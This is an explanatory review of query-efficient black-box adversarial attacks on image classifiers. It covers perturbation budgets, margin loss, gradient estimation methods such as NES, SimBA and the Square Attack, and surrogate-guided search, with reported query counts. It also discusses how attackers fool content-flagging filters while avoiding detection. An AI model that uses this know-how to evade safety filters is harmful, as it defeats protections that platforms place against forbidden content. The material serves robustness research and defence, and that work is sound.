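# Query-efficient black-box adversarial attacks using ensembles of surrogate models

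## What does an attacker who can only query a classifier know, and what counts as success?

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly so that a machine-learning model gets it wrong. The best-studied case is the image classifier, a neural network that assigns a picture to one of a fixed list of classes. A small change to the pixel values, often too small for a person to notice, can lead the network to label a butterfly as a primate. An attacker with a full copy of the network can compute such a change directly. The task is harder for an attacker who can only send images to the network and read its answers, and researchers measure the difficulty by counting the queries the attacker needs.

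The network under attack is the victim model, and a query is one input sent to it together with the one answer received. In image-space search, the attacker uses those answers to adjust the pixel values themselves. In a newer family of attacks, the attacker collects other classifiers that are open to full inspection (surrogate models) and builds a single change to the image against the whole set (the ensemble). The victim's answers are used only to adjust the ensemble weights. These are N non-negative numbers, summing to 1, that set how much each of the N surrogates counts. Cai, Song and colleagues (2022) reported in *Blackbox Attacks via Surrogate Ensemble Search* that searching the weights of 20 surrogates took two or three queries per image on average, while three rival methods took between 70 and 270. The difference may not be due to searching 20 numbers instead of 150,000 pixel values,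 and judging whether it is requires comparing what each attacker knows and how each paper counts queries.

### From image to label

To a classifier an image is a list of numbers. Inception v3, a network that many of these experiments attack, takes 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values each, or 268,203 numbers. The network f maps this list x to a vector z with one entry for each of C classes. These entries are the logits, and they can be any real numbers. The softmax function turns them into positive values that sum to 1:

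p_c = exp(z_c) / Σ_j exp(z_j)

Softmax turns logits of 2, 1 and 0, for instance, into probabilities of 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The classifier's label is the class with the largest entry. Softmax preserves order, so logits and probabilities give the same label.

### The perturbation budget

The attacker adds a perturbation δ, with one number for each value in the image x, and submits x + δ. The perturbation budget ε limits the size of δ, so that ‖δ‖ ≤ ε for some choice of norm. The ℓ∞ norm is the largest change to any single value. The ℓ2 norm is the Euclidean length of δ, the square root of the sum of the squared changes.

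Cai and colleagues mostly use ℓ∞ ≤ 16 on the usual 0–255 scale of colour values. The attacker can therefore change every colour value in the image by up to 16 levels in either direction, about 6% of the range, as long as the result stays between 0 and 255. Their alternative budget is ℓ2 ≤ 3,128. For an image of 224 × 224 pixels, this allows a root-mean-square change of about 8 levels, though the attacker may concentrate the change in one region. The two budgets are not equivalent, because a perturbation that used the full 16 levels everywhere would have an ℓ2 length of about 6,200.

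Query counts mean little without the perturbation budget, ε. In *Parsimonious Black-Box Adversarial Attacks via Efficient Combinatorial Optimization*, Moon, An and Song (2019) ran the same image-space attack on Inception v3 at several budgets. When they cut ε from 5% of the colour range to 1%, the share of images fooled within 10,000 queries fell from 98.5% to 81.3%, and the mean number of queries rose from 722 to 2,141.

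Carlini and Wagner (2016) caution in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* that no norm measures human perception perfectly. A pattern with a strength of 16 levels may well be visible on a patch of clear sky, so a limit of that size is best read as a convention for comparing attacks.

### What the attacker can see

In the white-box setting, the attacker has the network's parameters and can compute the gradient of any chosen loss with respect to the pixels. In the black-box setting, the attacker can only query the network. *Black-box Adversarial Attacks with Limited Queries and Information* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2018) starts with a classifier that returns the probability of every class, then considers services that return less. At the time, Google's Cloud Vision service returned scores for only a few top labels, and those scores did not sum to one. Photo-tagging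 apps returned labels without scores.

An attack is score-based if the victim returns class scores and hard-label if it returns only the top label. Hard-label attacks need many more queries. Ilyas and colleagues attacked an ImageNet classifier, which sorts photographs into 1,000 classes, and tried to make it assign a particular wrong label to each image. Their attack needed a median of 11,550 queries with all the class probabilities, 49,624 with only the top label and its probability, and about 2.7 million with the top label alone.

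An attacker may also know much that does not come from the victim's answers. *SoK*, a survey of 164 black-box attacks by Suya, Suri and colleagues (2023), sorts them by four assumptions: whether the attacker can query the victim before the final attempt, how detailed the answers are, how closely the attacker's own data resemble the victim's training data, and how much of that data the attacker has. Publicly released models also count as part of the attacker's knowledge, because a surrogate trained on the same data as the victim carries information about that data. Weight search relies heavily on such models. In the experiments of Cai and colleagues, the surrogates and most of the victims are ImageNet classifiers from one public library, so the attacker cannot look inside the victim but starts with 20 models that closely resemble it.

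An image-space attack with no surrogates has less information than one that uses them, so directly comparing their query counts can credit a search method with savings that come from the surrogates. For example, an earlier paper had reported that its surrogate-guided method, ODS-RGF, beat the Square Attack, an image-space search that uses no surrogates. When Suya and colleagues re-ran the comparison, ODS-RGF needed 1,242 queries on average and the Square Attack needed 2,317. They then gave the Square Attack the same four surrogates by trying perturbations built on the surrogates first and running the Square Attack only on the images where these failed. This reduced the mean to 117 queries.

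### Goals and the margin loss

An untargeted attack succeeds if the victim assigns any label other than the correct one, y. With 1,000 classes, that leaves 999 acceptable labels. A targeted attack succeeds only if the victim assigns one chosen wrong label, y*. Moon and colleagues ran their attack both ways on the same network at the same budget. The untargeted version took 722 queries on average and the targeted version took 7,485, and both fooled the network on nearly every image. How researchers choose y* also matters. Carlini and Wagner distinguish between a random wrong class, the easiest one for the image, and the hardest.

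To search for a perturbation, the attacker needs a number that shows how far away success is. Most of the work discussed here uses the margin loss, which goes back to Carlini and Wagner. For a targeted attack it is

L(z, y*) = max( max_{j≠y*} z_j − z_{y*} , −κ )

The inner part is the highest logit among the other classes minus the target's logit. Suppose "butterfly" has the highest logit, 7.4, and the target, "primate", has 3.1. The loss is 4.3, so the attack has not yet succeeded. If a better perturbation changes these logits to 5.2 and 6.0, the loss is −0.8. A negative loss means the target's logit is the highest, so the classifier outputs the target label. For an untargeted attack, the inner part is instead the correct class's logit minus the highest logit among the other classes.

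The constant κ ≥ 0 sets how far the attacker keeps raising the target class's score above the others after the label has flipped. With κ = 0, the loss stops at zero once the target's score equals the highest other score, while with κ = 5 it keeps falling until the target leads by 5. A larger lead can help a perturbation built on one model work on another.

An attacker who receives probabilities instead of logits can still compute the margin exactly. Each log-probability is the logit minus a term that is the same for every class, so the difference between two log-probabilities equals the difference between the two logits. A hard-label victim returns only enough to tell whether the margin is negative, so the attacker cannot distinguish a failed query that came close from one that was nowhere near.

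### Projected gradient descent

When the attacker does hold the model, the standard way to lower this loss is projected gradient descent (PGD), which the literature credits to Madry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*. They used it as one half of a training method, in which an inner step finds the worst perturbation and an outer step adjusts the network to withstand it. Each PGD step is

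δ ← Π_ε( δ − λ · sign(∇_δ L(f(x + δ), y*)) )

The gradient ∇_δ L has one entry per pixel value and gives the direction in which the loss rises. The sign function keeps only the sign of each entry, so every pixel value moves by the same step λ, against the gradient. The projection Π_ε then brings the result back within the budget, which for ℓ∞ means clipping each entry of δ to the interval from −ε to ε.

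Using only the signs of the gradient suits the ℓ∞ budget. Over a small region the loss is roughly linear in δ, and a linear function on a box reaches its minimum at a corner, where every entry equals +ε or −ε. Moon and colleagues ran PGD to convergence and found that it mostly ended at such corners. The step size that Cai and colleagues chose also pushes δ toward a corner. With ε = 16 and ten steps, they move each entry 4.8 levels at a time, so an entry whose gradient keeps its sign reaches the limit on the fourth step.

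PGD on a surrogate uses no queries because the attacker runs it on their own computer, and every surrogate method relies on this. To run PGD on the victim itself, the attacker must first estimate the gradient from queries. Moon and colleagues fooled the victim on 99.9% of their ImageNet test images with 20 PGD steps that used its true gradient, which a query-only attacker doesn't have.

### Keeping score

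The basic measure is the success rate, the share of attacked images on which the attack succeeds within the query limit. Moon and colleagues attack only images that the victim first classifies correctly, because otherwise the victim's ordinary mistakes would count as successes in an untargeted test. A low query limit favours attacks that make quick early progress over those that keep improving with more queries, and limits vary widely. Cai and colleagues allowed rival methods 500 queries and their own at most 50, while the original papers behind two of those rivals had allowed 10,000 and 50,000.

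Papers report the mean or median number of queries, and the mean is misleading when it covers only successes. For example, suppose two hypothetical attacks are run on the same ten images, with a limit of 500 queries per image. Attack A fools five images with 10 queries each. Attack B fools the same five with 10 queries each, and four more with 400 each. B's mean is about 183 queries and A's is 10, even though B fools more images and needs no more queries on the five that both fool.

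| | Attack A | Attack B |
|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 50% | 90% |
| Mean queries, successes only | 10 | 183 |
| Mean queries, each failure counted as 500 | 255 | 215 |

B is at least as good as A on every image, but its mean query count over successes is 18 times worse because it includes the hard images that A never solves. The median over successes is 10 for both, so it doesn't show the difference.

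One repair is to count each failure at the full query limit, as in the last row. Moon and colleagues also report the mean over only the images that a weaker baseline also fooled. On CIFAR-10, a set of small images in ten classes, this widened their lead over the best earlier method from 33% fewer queries to 53% fewer. *Prior Convictions* (Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry, 2018) plots success against queries used and compares means at equal success rates, which is probably the most informative choice.

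Cai and colleagues compare their weight-search method with a hybrid that tries an ensemble perturbation first and falls back on the Square Attack. Against one victim model, the hybrid succeeded on 75.5% of images with the first query and on another 8.3% with the fallback, at an average of 238 queries. It failed on the remaining 16.2%. The reported mean of 24.5 queries matches an average over successes alone, which makes the hybrid look more efficient here. Counting 500 queries for each failure raises the mean to about 101. Weight search succeeded on 99.4% of images against the same model with a mean of 1.8 queries, and the same correction raises its mean only to about 5.

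### What a query costs

The most obvious cost of querying a classifier is money. Ilyas and colleagues cite a commercial detector of explicit images that in 2018 charged $2.40 per thousand queries after a free allowance, so an attack of a million queries would cost about $2,400. At that price, three queries cost less than a cent and a hundred cost 24 cents. The attacks that compete with weight search therefore differ little in price, and rate limits and the risk of detection matter more.

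Query counts also leave out the attacker's own computing time, so Suya and colleagues recommend reporting local running time next to the number of queries. Cai and colleagues needed about 18 seconds on a graphics card to prepare each query with 20 surrogates, compared with 2.4 seconds with four.

Counting queries also assumes that they all cost the same. Debenedetti, Carlini and Tramèr (2023), in *Evading Black-box Classifiers Without Breaking Eggs*, point out that many classifiers exist to catch forbidden content, and that a query the filter flags can lead to throttling or a suspended account. They propose

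cost = Q_total · c_0 + Q_flagged · c_flagged

with c_flagged far larger than c_0, and advise researchers to report both counts. In the hard-label attacks they examined, half or more of all queries were flagged: 244 of 328 for one of the most economical. Their own variants traded flagged queries for unflagged ones, sometimes at an extreme rate. One cut the flagged queries by a factor of 1.5 to 1.8 and multiplied the others by at least 350.

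Salmani, Abdollahpoorrostam and Moosavi-Dezfooli (2025), in *Rewriting the Budget*, object that this treats unflagged queries as nearly free. A million unflagged queries will exceed a platform's daily limits, and can cost more in total than the hundred flagged queries that go with them. Salmani et al. make the cost ratio between flagged and unflagged queries an explicit parameter, design the search around it, and report improvements of up to 40% in some settings.

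When an untargeted attack on such a filter stops at its first success, the filter has flagged every query but the last. An attack that succeeds on its third query has raised two flags, and one that succeeds on its 300th has raised 299. *Taking off the Rose-Tinted Glasses* (2024), a critique of how researchers model such attackers, argues that even a few hundred flagged queries are plenty to alert a defender. If so, the difference between three queries and 300 matters far more than the difference in price suggests.

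## Why does searching over pixels take so many queries?

Each query to a score-based victim gives the attacker one useful number, the loss on the submitted image. PGD needs the gradient of that loss, which has 150,528 entries for a colour image of 224 × 224 pixels. Image-space attacks differ mainly in how they work with far fewer queries.

### Measuring one pixel value at a time

An attacker can measure a slope without knowing the function behind it, by evaluating the function slightly to either side of a point and dividing the difference by the distance. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, applied this to image classifiers. Writing L(x) for the victim's loss on the image x, their estimate for the i-th pixel value is

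ĝ_i = ( L(x + h·e_i) − L(x − h·e_i) ) / 2h

Here e_i is 1 at position i and 0 everywhere else, and h is a small number. If h is 0.01 and the two answers are 4.3004 and 4.2996, the slope is 0.0008 / 0.02, or 0.04. The estimate's error shrinks with h², but a very small h makes the two answers so close that rounding or noise in the scores can hide the difference. In *Prior Convictions*, Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry therefore leave h as a setting to tune.

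At two queries per entry, one full gradient for Inception v3 takes 536,406 queries, and PGD needs a new gradient at every step. Chen and colleagues instead picked 128 entries at random, measured their slopes with 256 queries, updated only those entries and repeated. On ImageNet they also searched over a 32 × 32 pattern and enlarged it to the size of the image, which cut the number of variables from 268,203 to 3,072.

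The attacks still needed a very large number of queries. With a limit of 1,500 rounds per image, or 384,000 queries, the untargeted attack fooled Inception v3 on 88.9% of 150 images. In a deliberately hard targeted case, Chen and colleagues made the network label a bagel as a grand piano. The attack first succeeded in round 15,227, after about 3.9 million queries.

### Measuring along random directions

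The attacker can also change every pixel value at once. Let u be a pattern of random noise, with an independent draw from the standard normal distribution for each pixel value. The same difference taken along u approximates an inner product:

( L(x + σu) − L(x − σu) ) / 2σ ≈ ⟨∇L, u⟩

The inner product ⟨∇L, u⟩ multiplies the two vectors entry by entry and adds up the results. It is the slope of the loss in the direction u, and σ plays the role that h played before. Multiplying u by this slope gives a very crude estimate of the gradient, and averaging over n noise patterns improves it:

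ĝ = (1/n) Σ_i u_i · ( L(x + σu_i) − L(x − σu_i) ) / 2σ

Each term contains a small part that lies along the gradient and a large part that doesn't. The parts along the gradient add up in the average, while the rest tends to cancel. Ilyas and colleagues took this estimator from natural evolution strategies (NES), a family of methods for optimising functions without derivatives, and used the sign of ĝ in ordinary PGD steps. This was the attack that needed a median of 11,550 queries to reach a chosen wrong label, and it succeeded on 99.2% of the images. Ilyas and colleagues estimated that it used two to three orders of magnitude fewer queries than earlier gradient-estimation attacks.

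### How much of the gradient do q directions recover?

Let g be the gradient scaled to length 1, and let u be a random direction of length 1 in d dimensions. The cosine of the angle between them is ⟨u, g⟩. If we rotate the axes so that g lies along the first one, this cosine is the first entry of u. The d squared entries of u add up to 1, and because u is random, they all have the same average, so the expected squared cosine is 1/d. With d = 150,528, a typical cosine is about 0.0026, so a random direction is almost perpendicular to the gradient.

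Now suppose the attacker measures the slope along q random directions that are perpendicular to each other, and adds them up in proportion to their slopes:

ĝ = Σ_i ⟨g, u_i⟩ u_i

This ĝ is the projection of g onto the space that the q directions span. Its squared length is the sum of q squared cosines, each with an average of 1/d, so it captures q/d of the squared length of the gradient. The cosine between a unit vector and its projection equals the length of the projection, which gives

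cos²(ĝ, g) ≈ q/d, or q ≈ d · cos²(ĝ, g)

| Cosine with the true gradient | Directions needed for a 224 × 224 colour image |
|---|---|
| 0.05 | 376 |
| 0.1 | 1,505 |
| 0.2 | 6,021 |
| 0.5 | 37,632 |

Each direction takes two queries with the symmetric difference, or one if the attacker reuses the loss at x. The noise patterns in NES are nearly perpendicular in so many dimensions, so the formula holds as long as q is far below d. For a short step of fixed length, the fall in the loss is proportional to the cosine, so a step estimated from 1,505 directions lowers the loss one-tenth as much as a step along the true gradient.

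An attacker who knows nothing about the gradient in advance can hardly do better than NES. *Prior Convictions* proves that the NES estimate is nearly the same as the least-squares estimate, which is the shortest vector that agrees with all the measured slopes. With far fewer than d measurements, least squares has the smallest error of any estimator that fits them exactly.

The same argument applies to single pixel values, since q randomly chosen entries of the gradient also hold q/d of its squared length on average. Noise patterns therefore recover no more of the gradient than single pixels do, and their advantage comes from the ℓ∞ budget. An attacker who has measured 1% of the pixel values can push only those values to the limit, which on a linear loss achieves about 1% of the possible decrease. The same number of noise patterns gives an estimate with a cosine of 0.1. This estimate assigns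 a sign to every pixel value, so the attacker can push all of them to the limit. If the entries of the gradient are roughly normally distributed, this achieves about 10% of the possible decrease. This difference probably explains part of the gap between NES and the attack of Chen and colleagues. The attacks also had different goals, since Chen and colleagues minimised the ℓ2 length of the perturbation along with the loss, while Ilyas and colleagues accepted any perturbation within the ℓ∞ limit.

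An attacker can fool a classifier with a poor estimate of the gradient. Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry took a single PGD step with a budget of 5% of the colour range, setting a random 20% of the gradient's signs correctly and the rest at random. This fooled the network on more than 60% of ImageNet images. Such a step achieves about a fifth of the possible linear decrease, which corresponds to a cosine of 0.2 between the estimated and true gradients. An estimate that accurate takes about 6,000 random directions.

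On a linear loss, spreading the measurements over many small steps works as well as using them all for one large step. The useful parts of the steps add up, while their errors are nearly perpendicular to one another, so the total error grows more slowly. K steps with n directions each therefore end with the same cosine with the gradient as one step with K × n directions. On a real network, the attacker also gains by measuring the slope again as it changes.

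### Rates for the whole search

The q/d formula describes a single estimate. Optimisation theory gives the number of queries needed for a whole search. *Square Attack* (Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues, 2019) proves a bound for random search, which proposes a random change and keeps it only if the loss falls. The proof assumes that the gradient changes by at most β per unit of distance, the perturbation is unconstrained, the proposals average to zero, and a proposal has some minimum expected overlap with every direction. Under these assumptions, the smallest expected gradient norm during T proposals shrinks at least as fast as 1/√T.

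The dimension is hidden in the overlap. A uniformly random direction of length 1 has an expected absolute overlap of about √(2/(πd)) with any fixed direction. Putting this into their bound and choosing the best step size gives

T ≈ 4π · d · β · Δ / τ²

as a sufficient number of queries to bring the expected gradient norm down to τ, where Δ is the largest possible decrease in the loss. The cost grows in proportion to d.

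Two earlier results for convex functions also show that the number of steps grows with the dimension d. Nesterov and Spokoiny (2017), in *Random Gradient-Free Minimization of Convex Functions*, showed that on smooth convex functions a method using random directions needs on the order of d times as many steps as gradient descent. Duchi, Jordan and colleagues (2015), in *Optimal Rates for Zero-Order Convex Optimization*, studied convex problems with noisy function values, where the optimizer can evaluate the function at two points under the same noise. After a given number of steps, the error is about √d times as large as with true gradients, so reaching the same error takes about d times as many steps. They also proved that no method can improve on this in general by more than constant or logarithmic factors.

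Image classifiers meet few of these conditions. Their loss is not convex, many networks have kinks where the gradient jumps, and the pixel values must stay within the budget. Even the square-shaped proposals of Andriushchenko and colleagues do not directly satisfy their own overlap condition. The attacker also doesn't need to reach a point where the gradient vanishes, because the attack ends as soon as the margin turns negative. The rates are a guide to how the number of queries grows with d when the attacker doesn't know the gradient's direction, but they can't predict how many queries a particular image will take.

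The number of queries needed by the attacks in this section grows in proportion to d, whereas an exhaustive search would need exponentially many. If each of the 150,528 pixel values could change only by +ε or −ε, there would be 2^150,528 perturbations to try, a number with more than 45,000 digits. Trying them all would guarantee finding the best one, but these attacks only move downhill until they find one that works. Replacing the 150,528 variables with 20 would reduce the number of queries needed to estimate the downhill direction equally well by a factor of about 7,500, provided that the 20 variables can still express a useful direction.

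### Using what the attacker already knows about gradients

The proviso about useful directions can be made exact. Suppose the attacker searches only within a space of m dimensions, and the best direction in that space has a cosine of ρ with the true gradient. Measuring q directions inside the space gives

cos²(ĝ, g) ≈ ρ² · q/m

Searching within the space reduces the number of directions the attacker needs by a factor of ρ² · d/m, compared with searching all d dimensions. If the space is random, ρ² averages m/d, so the factor averages 1 and restricting the search saves nothing. The attacker needs fewer directions only if the space contains more of the gradient than a random space of the same size would. The attacker can choose such a space using general facts about images or, with a surrogate, another network's gradient.

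*Prior Convictions* uses two general facts about gradients. First, neighbouring pixels tend to have similar gradient entries, so the attacker can divide the image into square tiles and estimate one value per tile and colour. Tiles of 5 × 5 pixels reduce the dimension by a factor of 25. If the tiled gradient had, say, a cosine of 0.6 with the original, the attacker would need one ninth as many directions. Second, gradients at successive steps are similar, with a cosine of about 0.9 along the path of an NES attack, so an attacker who discards the old estimate at every step loses most of the information gained from earlier queries.

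The resulting attack, Bandits, is named after bandit optimisation, where a player learns only the loss of the action just taken. It keeps a running estimate v of the gradient. In each round, the attacker forms two directions by adding a random pattern to v and subtracting it from v, tests the image moved slightly in each direction, and shifts v towards the direction that did better. The attacker then moves the image a step along v. Two queries per step are enough because v already carries information from earlier rounds.

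Ilyas, Engstrom and Madry compared the methods on Inception v3 with an ℓ∞ budget and a limit of 10,000 queries:

| | Failure rate | Mean queries, successes only | Mean queries on images that NES fooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| NES | 22.2% | 1,735 | 1,735 |
| Bandits, running estimate only | 11.6% | 1,781 | 1,214 |
| Bandits, running estimate and tiles | 4.6% | 1,117 | 703 |

The running estimate halves the number of failures. The mean query count over successes understates this improvement because it now includes harder images. On the images where NES succeeds, the running estimate alone cuts queries by 30%, and adding the tiles brings the total reduction to about 60%.

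### Testing one direction and moving at once

Guo, Gardner and colleagues (2019) dropped the gradient estimate in *Simple Black-box Adversarial Attacks*. Their method, SimBA, picks directions at random from a mutually perpendicular set and never uses one twice, so later steps can't cancel earlier ones. The attacker adds a small step in the chosen direction to the image and keeps it if the probability of the correct class falls. Otherwise the attacker tries subtracting the step, and moves on if neither helps. An update takes 1.4 to 1.5 queries on average.

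On a linear loss, SimBA is about as efficient as NES. After q steps of equal size along random directions, the perturbation has a cosine of about 0.8 · √(q/d) with the gradient. The factor of 0.8 arises because SimBA ignores how steep the loss is along each direction, but SimBA mostly makes up for this by using fewer queries per direction than NES. Yet when Guo and colleagues tested both on ResNet-50, SimBA needed 1,665 queries on average and succeeded on 98.6% of images, while NES needed 28,174 and succeeded on 85.4%. They ran NES with its default settings, so poor tuning may explain part of the gap.

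The number of queries depends on which directions the attack searches. SimBA can change one colour value of one pixel at a time, or it can use waves that span the whole image, taken from the discrete cosine transform (DCT). Low-frequency waves are broad, smooth patterns. Guo and colleagues found that adding or subtracting a step lowered the correct class's probability for 98% of the low-frequency directions but only 73% of the single-pixel ones, and that the probability changed faster along the low-frequency directions. Switching from single pixels to low-frequency waves reduced the median number of queries for an untargeted attack from 944 to 582.

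Restricting the search this way also makes the attack fail on some images. In targeted attacks, the low-frequency version took a median of 4,854 queries, compared with 7,038 for single pixels, but it still failed on about 2.5% of the images after 60,000 queries. The single-pixel version eventually succeeded on all of them. Using low frequencies did not help on CIFAR-10, whose images have only 3,072 values. Targeted attacks there took an average of 353 queries with low frequencies and 322 without.

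*Attacking deep networks with surrogate-based adversarial black-box methods is easy* (2022) describes a test in which SimBA used the main directions found in a collection of gradients. These directions easily beat single pixels but did no better than DCT patterns with a well-chosen frequency limit. This suggests that there may be no better fixed list of directions to use for all images, and that reducing queries further would require information about the particular image under attack.

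### Random squares

The Square Attack searches the full pixel space but tries only a narrow class of changes. It starts by covering the image with vertical stripes one pixel wide, shifting each colour channel of a stripe by +ε or −ε at random. At each later step, it picks a square at a random position and resets the perturbation there to +ε or −ε in each colour channel. The attacker sends the new image to the victim and keeps the square if the loss falls. The squares start large and shrink on a fixed schedule. With 10,000 queries available, their area halves eight times, first after 10 queries and next after 50.

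Several features make these proposals better than random directions. Almost every value stays at the edge of the budget, where successful ℓ∞ perturbations usually lie. A later square can overwrite a bad earlier one, which SimBA's perpendicular steps can't do. Convolutional networks, which process images by sliding small filters over them, also respond strongly to stripes and to patches of uniform colour. There are also few possible proposals. A square with a side of 50 pixels has 30,625 positions in a 224 × 224 image and eight colour combinations, which gives 245,000 proposals at that size.

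In untargeted ℓ∞ attacks on ImageNet networks, Andriushchenko and colleagues reduced the mean number of queries by a factor of 1.8 to 3 compared with the best earlier attack. Their method never measures a local slope, so it also works on networks with misleading gradients (gradient masking).

### Recent measurements

In *Reinforcement Learning Inspired Black-box Adversarial Attacks for Computer Vision*, Krone, Hoemann and Hallerbach (2026) ran SimBA and the Square Attack alongside their own method, RIBA. None of the three uses an external surrogate. RIBA trains a tiny network on the victim model's outputs for the image under attack to predict how well a new perturbation will work. It uses these predictions to improve the probability distribution from which it draws the next perturbation. On ImageNet, it searches over a 32 × 32 pattern and enlarges it.

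The table gives the success rate of untargeted attacks limited to 10,000 queries, followed by the mean and median number of queries the successful attacks used. The ℓ∞ budget was 5% of the colour range on ImageNet and about 3% on CIFAR-10. ViT-B/16 is a vision transformer, a network that splits an image into patches and relates them to each other without convolutional filters.

| | ResNet-18, CIFAR-10 | Inception v3, ImageNet | ViT-B/16, ImageNet |
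|---|---|---|---|
| SimBA | 99.8%; 233; 116 | 84.8%; 1,567; 1,021 | 80.4%; 1,154; 690 |
| Square Attack | 100%; 147; 67 | 99.6%; 221; 31 | 99.9%; 204; 102 |
| RIBA | 100%; 107; 50 | 99.2%; 239; 66 | 100%; 311; 79 |

The Square Attack needs a median of 31 queries on Inception v3, far fewer than random directions could explain. With 268,203 pixel values, a gradient estimate from 31 random directions has a cosine similarity of about 0.01 with the true gradient. On the transformer, the median is three times as high. Krone and colleagues attribute this to the stripes the attack starts with, which its inventors designed for convolutional networks. If they are right, much of the reduction in queries comes from knowing the target network's type.

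Whether RIBA needs fewer queries than the Square Attack depends on the measure. On the transformer, RIBA's median is 23% lower but its mean is 52% higher. On Inception v3, the Square Attack has the lower median and mean, but RIBA needs fewer queries on the hardest 5% of images, averaging 2,069 against the Square Attack's 2,779. Those images account for more than half of the Square Attack's queries, so it needs far fewer on a typical image than its mean of 221.

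Estimating gradients from queries alone still works poorly when very few queries are allowed. *Discovering Natural Transformation Vulnerabilities in Black-Box Vision Models* (Song, Go and Jung, 2026) allowed at most 100 per image. Within that limit, AdvFlow, which applies NES to the internal variables of a pre-trained image generator, fooled ResNet-50 on 18.6% of the images and Swin, a transformer, on 4.1%. The paper's own method also uses no surrogate and had the highest success rate on all eight victims tested, but it solves an easier problem because it doesn't limit how far the pixel values may change. A language model proposes edits to the background, the weather or the materials in the picture, and an image editor carries them out.

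## How much do smaller search spaces and a surrogate's gradients save?

A fixed list of search directions, such as smooth waves or square tiles, can only use properties that images share. An attacker with a surrogate can also compute its gradient at the specific image under attack. If the two networks respond to similar features, the surrogate's gradient points partly in the same direction as the victim's.

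The attacks in this section all use surrogates, but they search for the perturbation itself, or for a short code that a trained generator turns into one, rather than for ensemble weights. Their query savings range from almost nothing to more than 90%, depending on how closely the surrogates resemble the victim and how heavily the attacker relies on them.

### What one good direction is worth

Cheng, Wu and Zhu (2021), in *On the Convergence of Prior-Guided Zeroth-Order Optimization Algorithms*, work out how much a direction known in advance can contribute. Their attacker measures the slope of the victim's loss along the surrogate's gradient and along q random directions, all perpendicular to one another, and adds up the directions in proportion to their slopes. If the surrogate's gradient has a cosine of α with the true gradient g, the estimate ĝ satisfies, on average,

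cos²(ĝ, g) = α² + (1 − α²) · q/(d − 1)

The surrogate's direction captures a share α² of the gradient's squared length. The rest lies in the other d − 1 dimensions, where q random directions capture a share q/(d − 1) of it. The best estimate from measurements along all these directions has a squared cosine with the gradient equal to the total share captured.

For a 224 × 224 colour image, a surrogate with α = 0.1 and 50 random directions give an expected squared cosine of 0.0103, which corresponds to a cosine of about 0.10. Without the surrogate, 51 random directions give a squared cosine of 0.00034 and a cosine of 0.018. The one query along the surrogate's direction contributes as much as 1,505 random directions would, and the other 50 queries add almost nothing.

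For smooth convex functions, Cheng, Wu and Zhu also bound the error that remains after T steps:

error ≤ 2LR² / (a(T + 1))

Here a is a lower limit on the expected squared cosine at every step, L limits how fast the gradient can change, and R measures how far from the minimum the search can get. The number of steps that guarantees a given accuracy is inversely proportional to a. In the example, the surrogate raises a by a factor of 30, so the bound on the number of queries falls by the same factor.

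A bad surrogate does little harm in this scheme. The surrogate's gradient is worth a query if its cosine similarity with the target model's gradient exceeds about 0.0026, the typical value for a random direction. Below that, the attacker wastes at most one query in 51. The random directions also let the attack search the whole image space, whereas an attack confined to a fixed subspace may be unable to reach the best solution.

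The bound has the same limitations as the earlier rates for convex functions, and it also takes α as given. Cheng, Wu and Zhu leave open how to bound α for a general prior, so the quality of surrogates has to be measured experimentally.

### Leaning the random directions towards a surrogate

An earlier attack mixes the surrogate's gradient into every direction it tests. Cheng, Dong and colleagues (2019), in *Improving Black-box Adversarial Attacks with a Transfer-based Prior*, call it P-RGF, for prior-guided random gradient-free. Its estimate resembles the one in NES, but it compares each new loss with the loss at the current image x:

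ĝ = (1/q) Σ_i u_i · ( L(x + σu_i) − L(x) ) / σ

u_i = √λ · v + √(1 − λ) · r_i

The vector v is the surrogate's gradient scaled to length 1, and each r_i is a random direction of length 1 perpendicular to v. The number λ, between 0 and 1, sets how strongly the test directions lean towards v. The attacker uses only the r_i when λ = 0 and only v when λ = 1. Setting λ to 1/d gives ordinary random directions.

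The best λ minimises the expected squared distance between the true gradient and the estimate, after rescaling the estimate to the best length. It depends on α, q and d:

- λ = 0 if α² ≤ 1/(d + 2q − 2)
- λ = 1 if α² ≥ (2q − 1)/(d + 2q − 2)
- otherwise, λ = (1 − α²)(α²(d + 2q − 2) − 1) / (2α²dq − α⁴d(d + 2q − 2) − 1)

On Inception v3 with 50 directions per step, a cosine of 0.01 gives λ = 0.013, and a cosine of 0.019 gives λ = 0.32. Just above 0.019, λ reaches 1, and the attacker skips the sampling and uses the surrogate's gradient unchanged. The threshold is this low because 50 random directions on their own reach a cosine of only 0.014.

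The attacker has to estimate α from queries. One query gives the slope along v, which equals α times the length of the true gradient. To estimate that length, the attacker measures slopes along ten random directions. On average, a squared slope is 1/d of the squared length, so multiplying the mean of the squared slopes by d and taking the square root gives the estimate. The length changes slowly, so P-RGF re-estimates it only every ten steps.

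Cheng, Dong and colleagues tested untargeted attacks on 1,000 ImageNet images, using ResNet-152 as the only surrogate. Each attack could make up to 10,000 queries and change the image by a root-mean-square of about 8 colour levels. The table gives the mean number of queries per successful attack. The success rates were all between 97.7% and 100%, so the means are comparable.

| | Inception v3 | VGG-16 | ResNet-50 |
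|---|---|---|---|
| Random directions | 1,309 | 749 | 673 |
| Random directions with tiles | 910 | 372 | 429 |
| P-RGF | 745 | 331 | 265 |
| P-RGF with tiles | 649 | 250 | 232 |

The surrogate alone saves between 43% and 61% of the queries, and tiles alone save between 30% and 50%. The two savings overlap. Adding the surrogate to an attack that already uses tiles saves a further 29% on Inception v3, 33% on VGG-16 and 46% on ResNet-50, the only victim from the surrogate's own family of networks.

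Adjusting λ matters as much as having the surrogate. On Inception v3, the attack took a mean of 1,021 queries with λ fixed at 0.05 and 1,119 with λ fixed at 0.5. Cheng, Dong and colleagues found that the surrogate's gradient is closest to the victim's at the start of an attack and becomes less similar as the perturbation grows, so no fixed value works well throughout the search. Part of the gain probably also comes from the steps where λ = 1, because they need no sampling.

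### Gradients from several surrogates

The gradients of different networks are nearly perpendicular, so several together are more useful than any single one. If k perpendicular gradients each have a cosine of α with the victim's gradient, the space they span captures kα² of its squared length. With four surrogates at a cosine of 0.1 each, that space would contain a direction whose cosine with the victim's gradient is 0.2.

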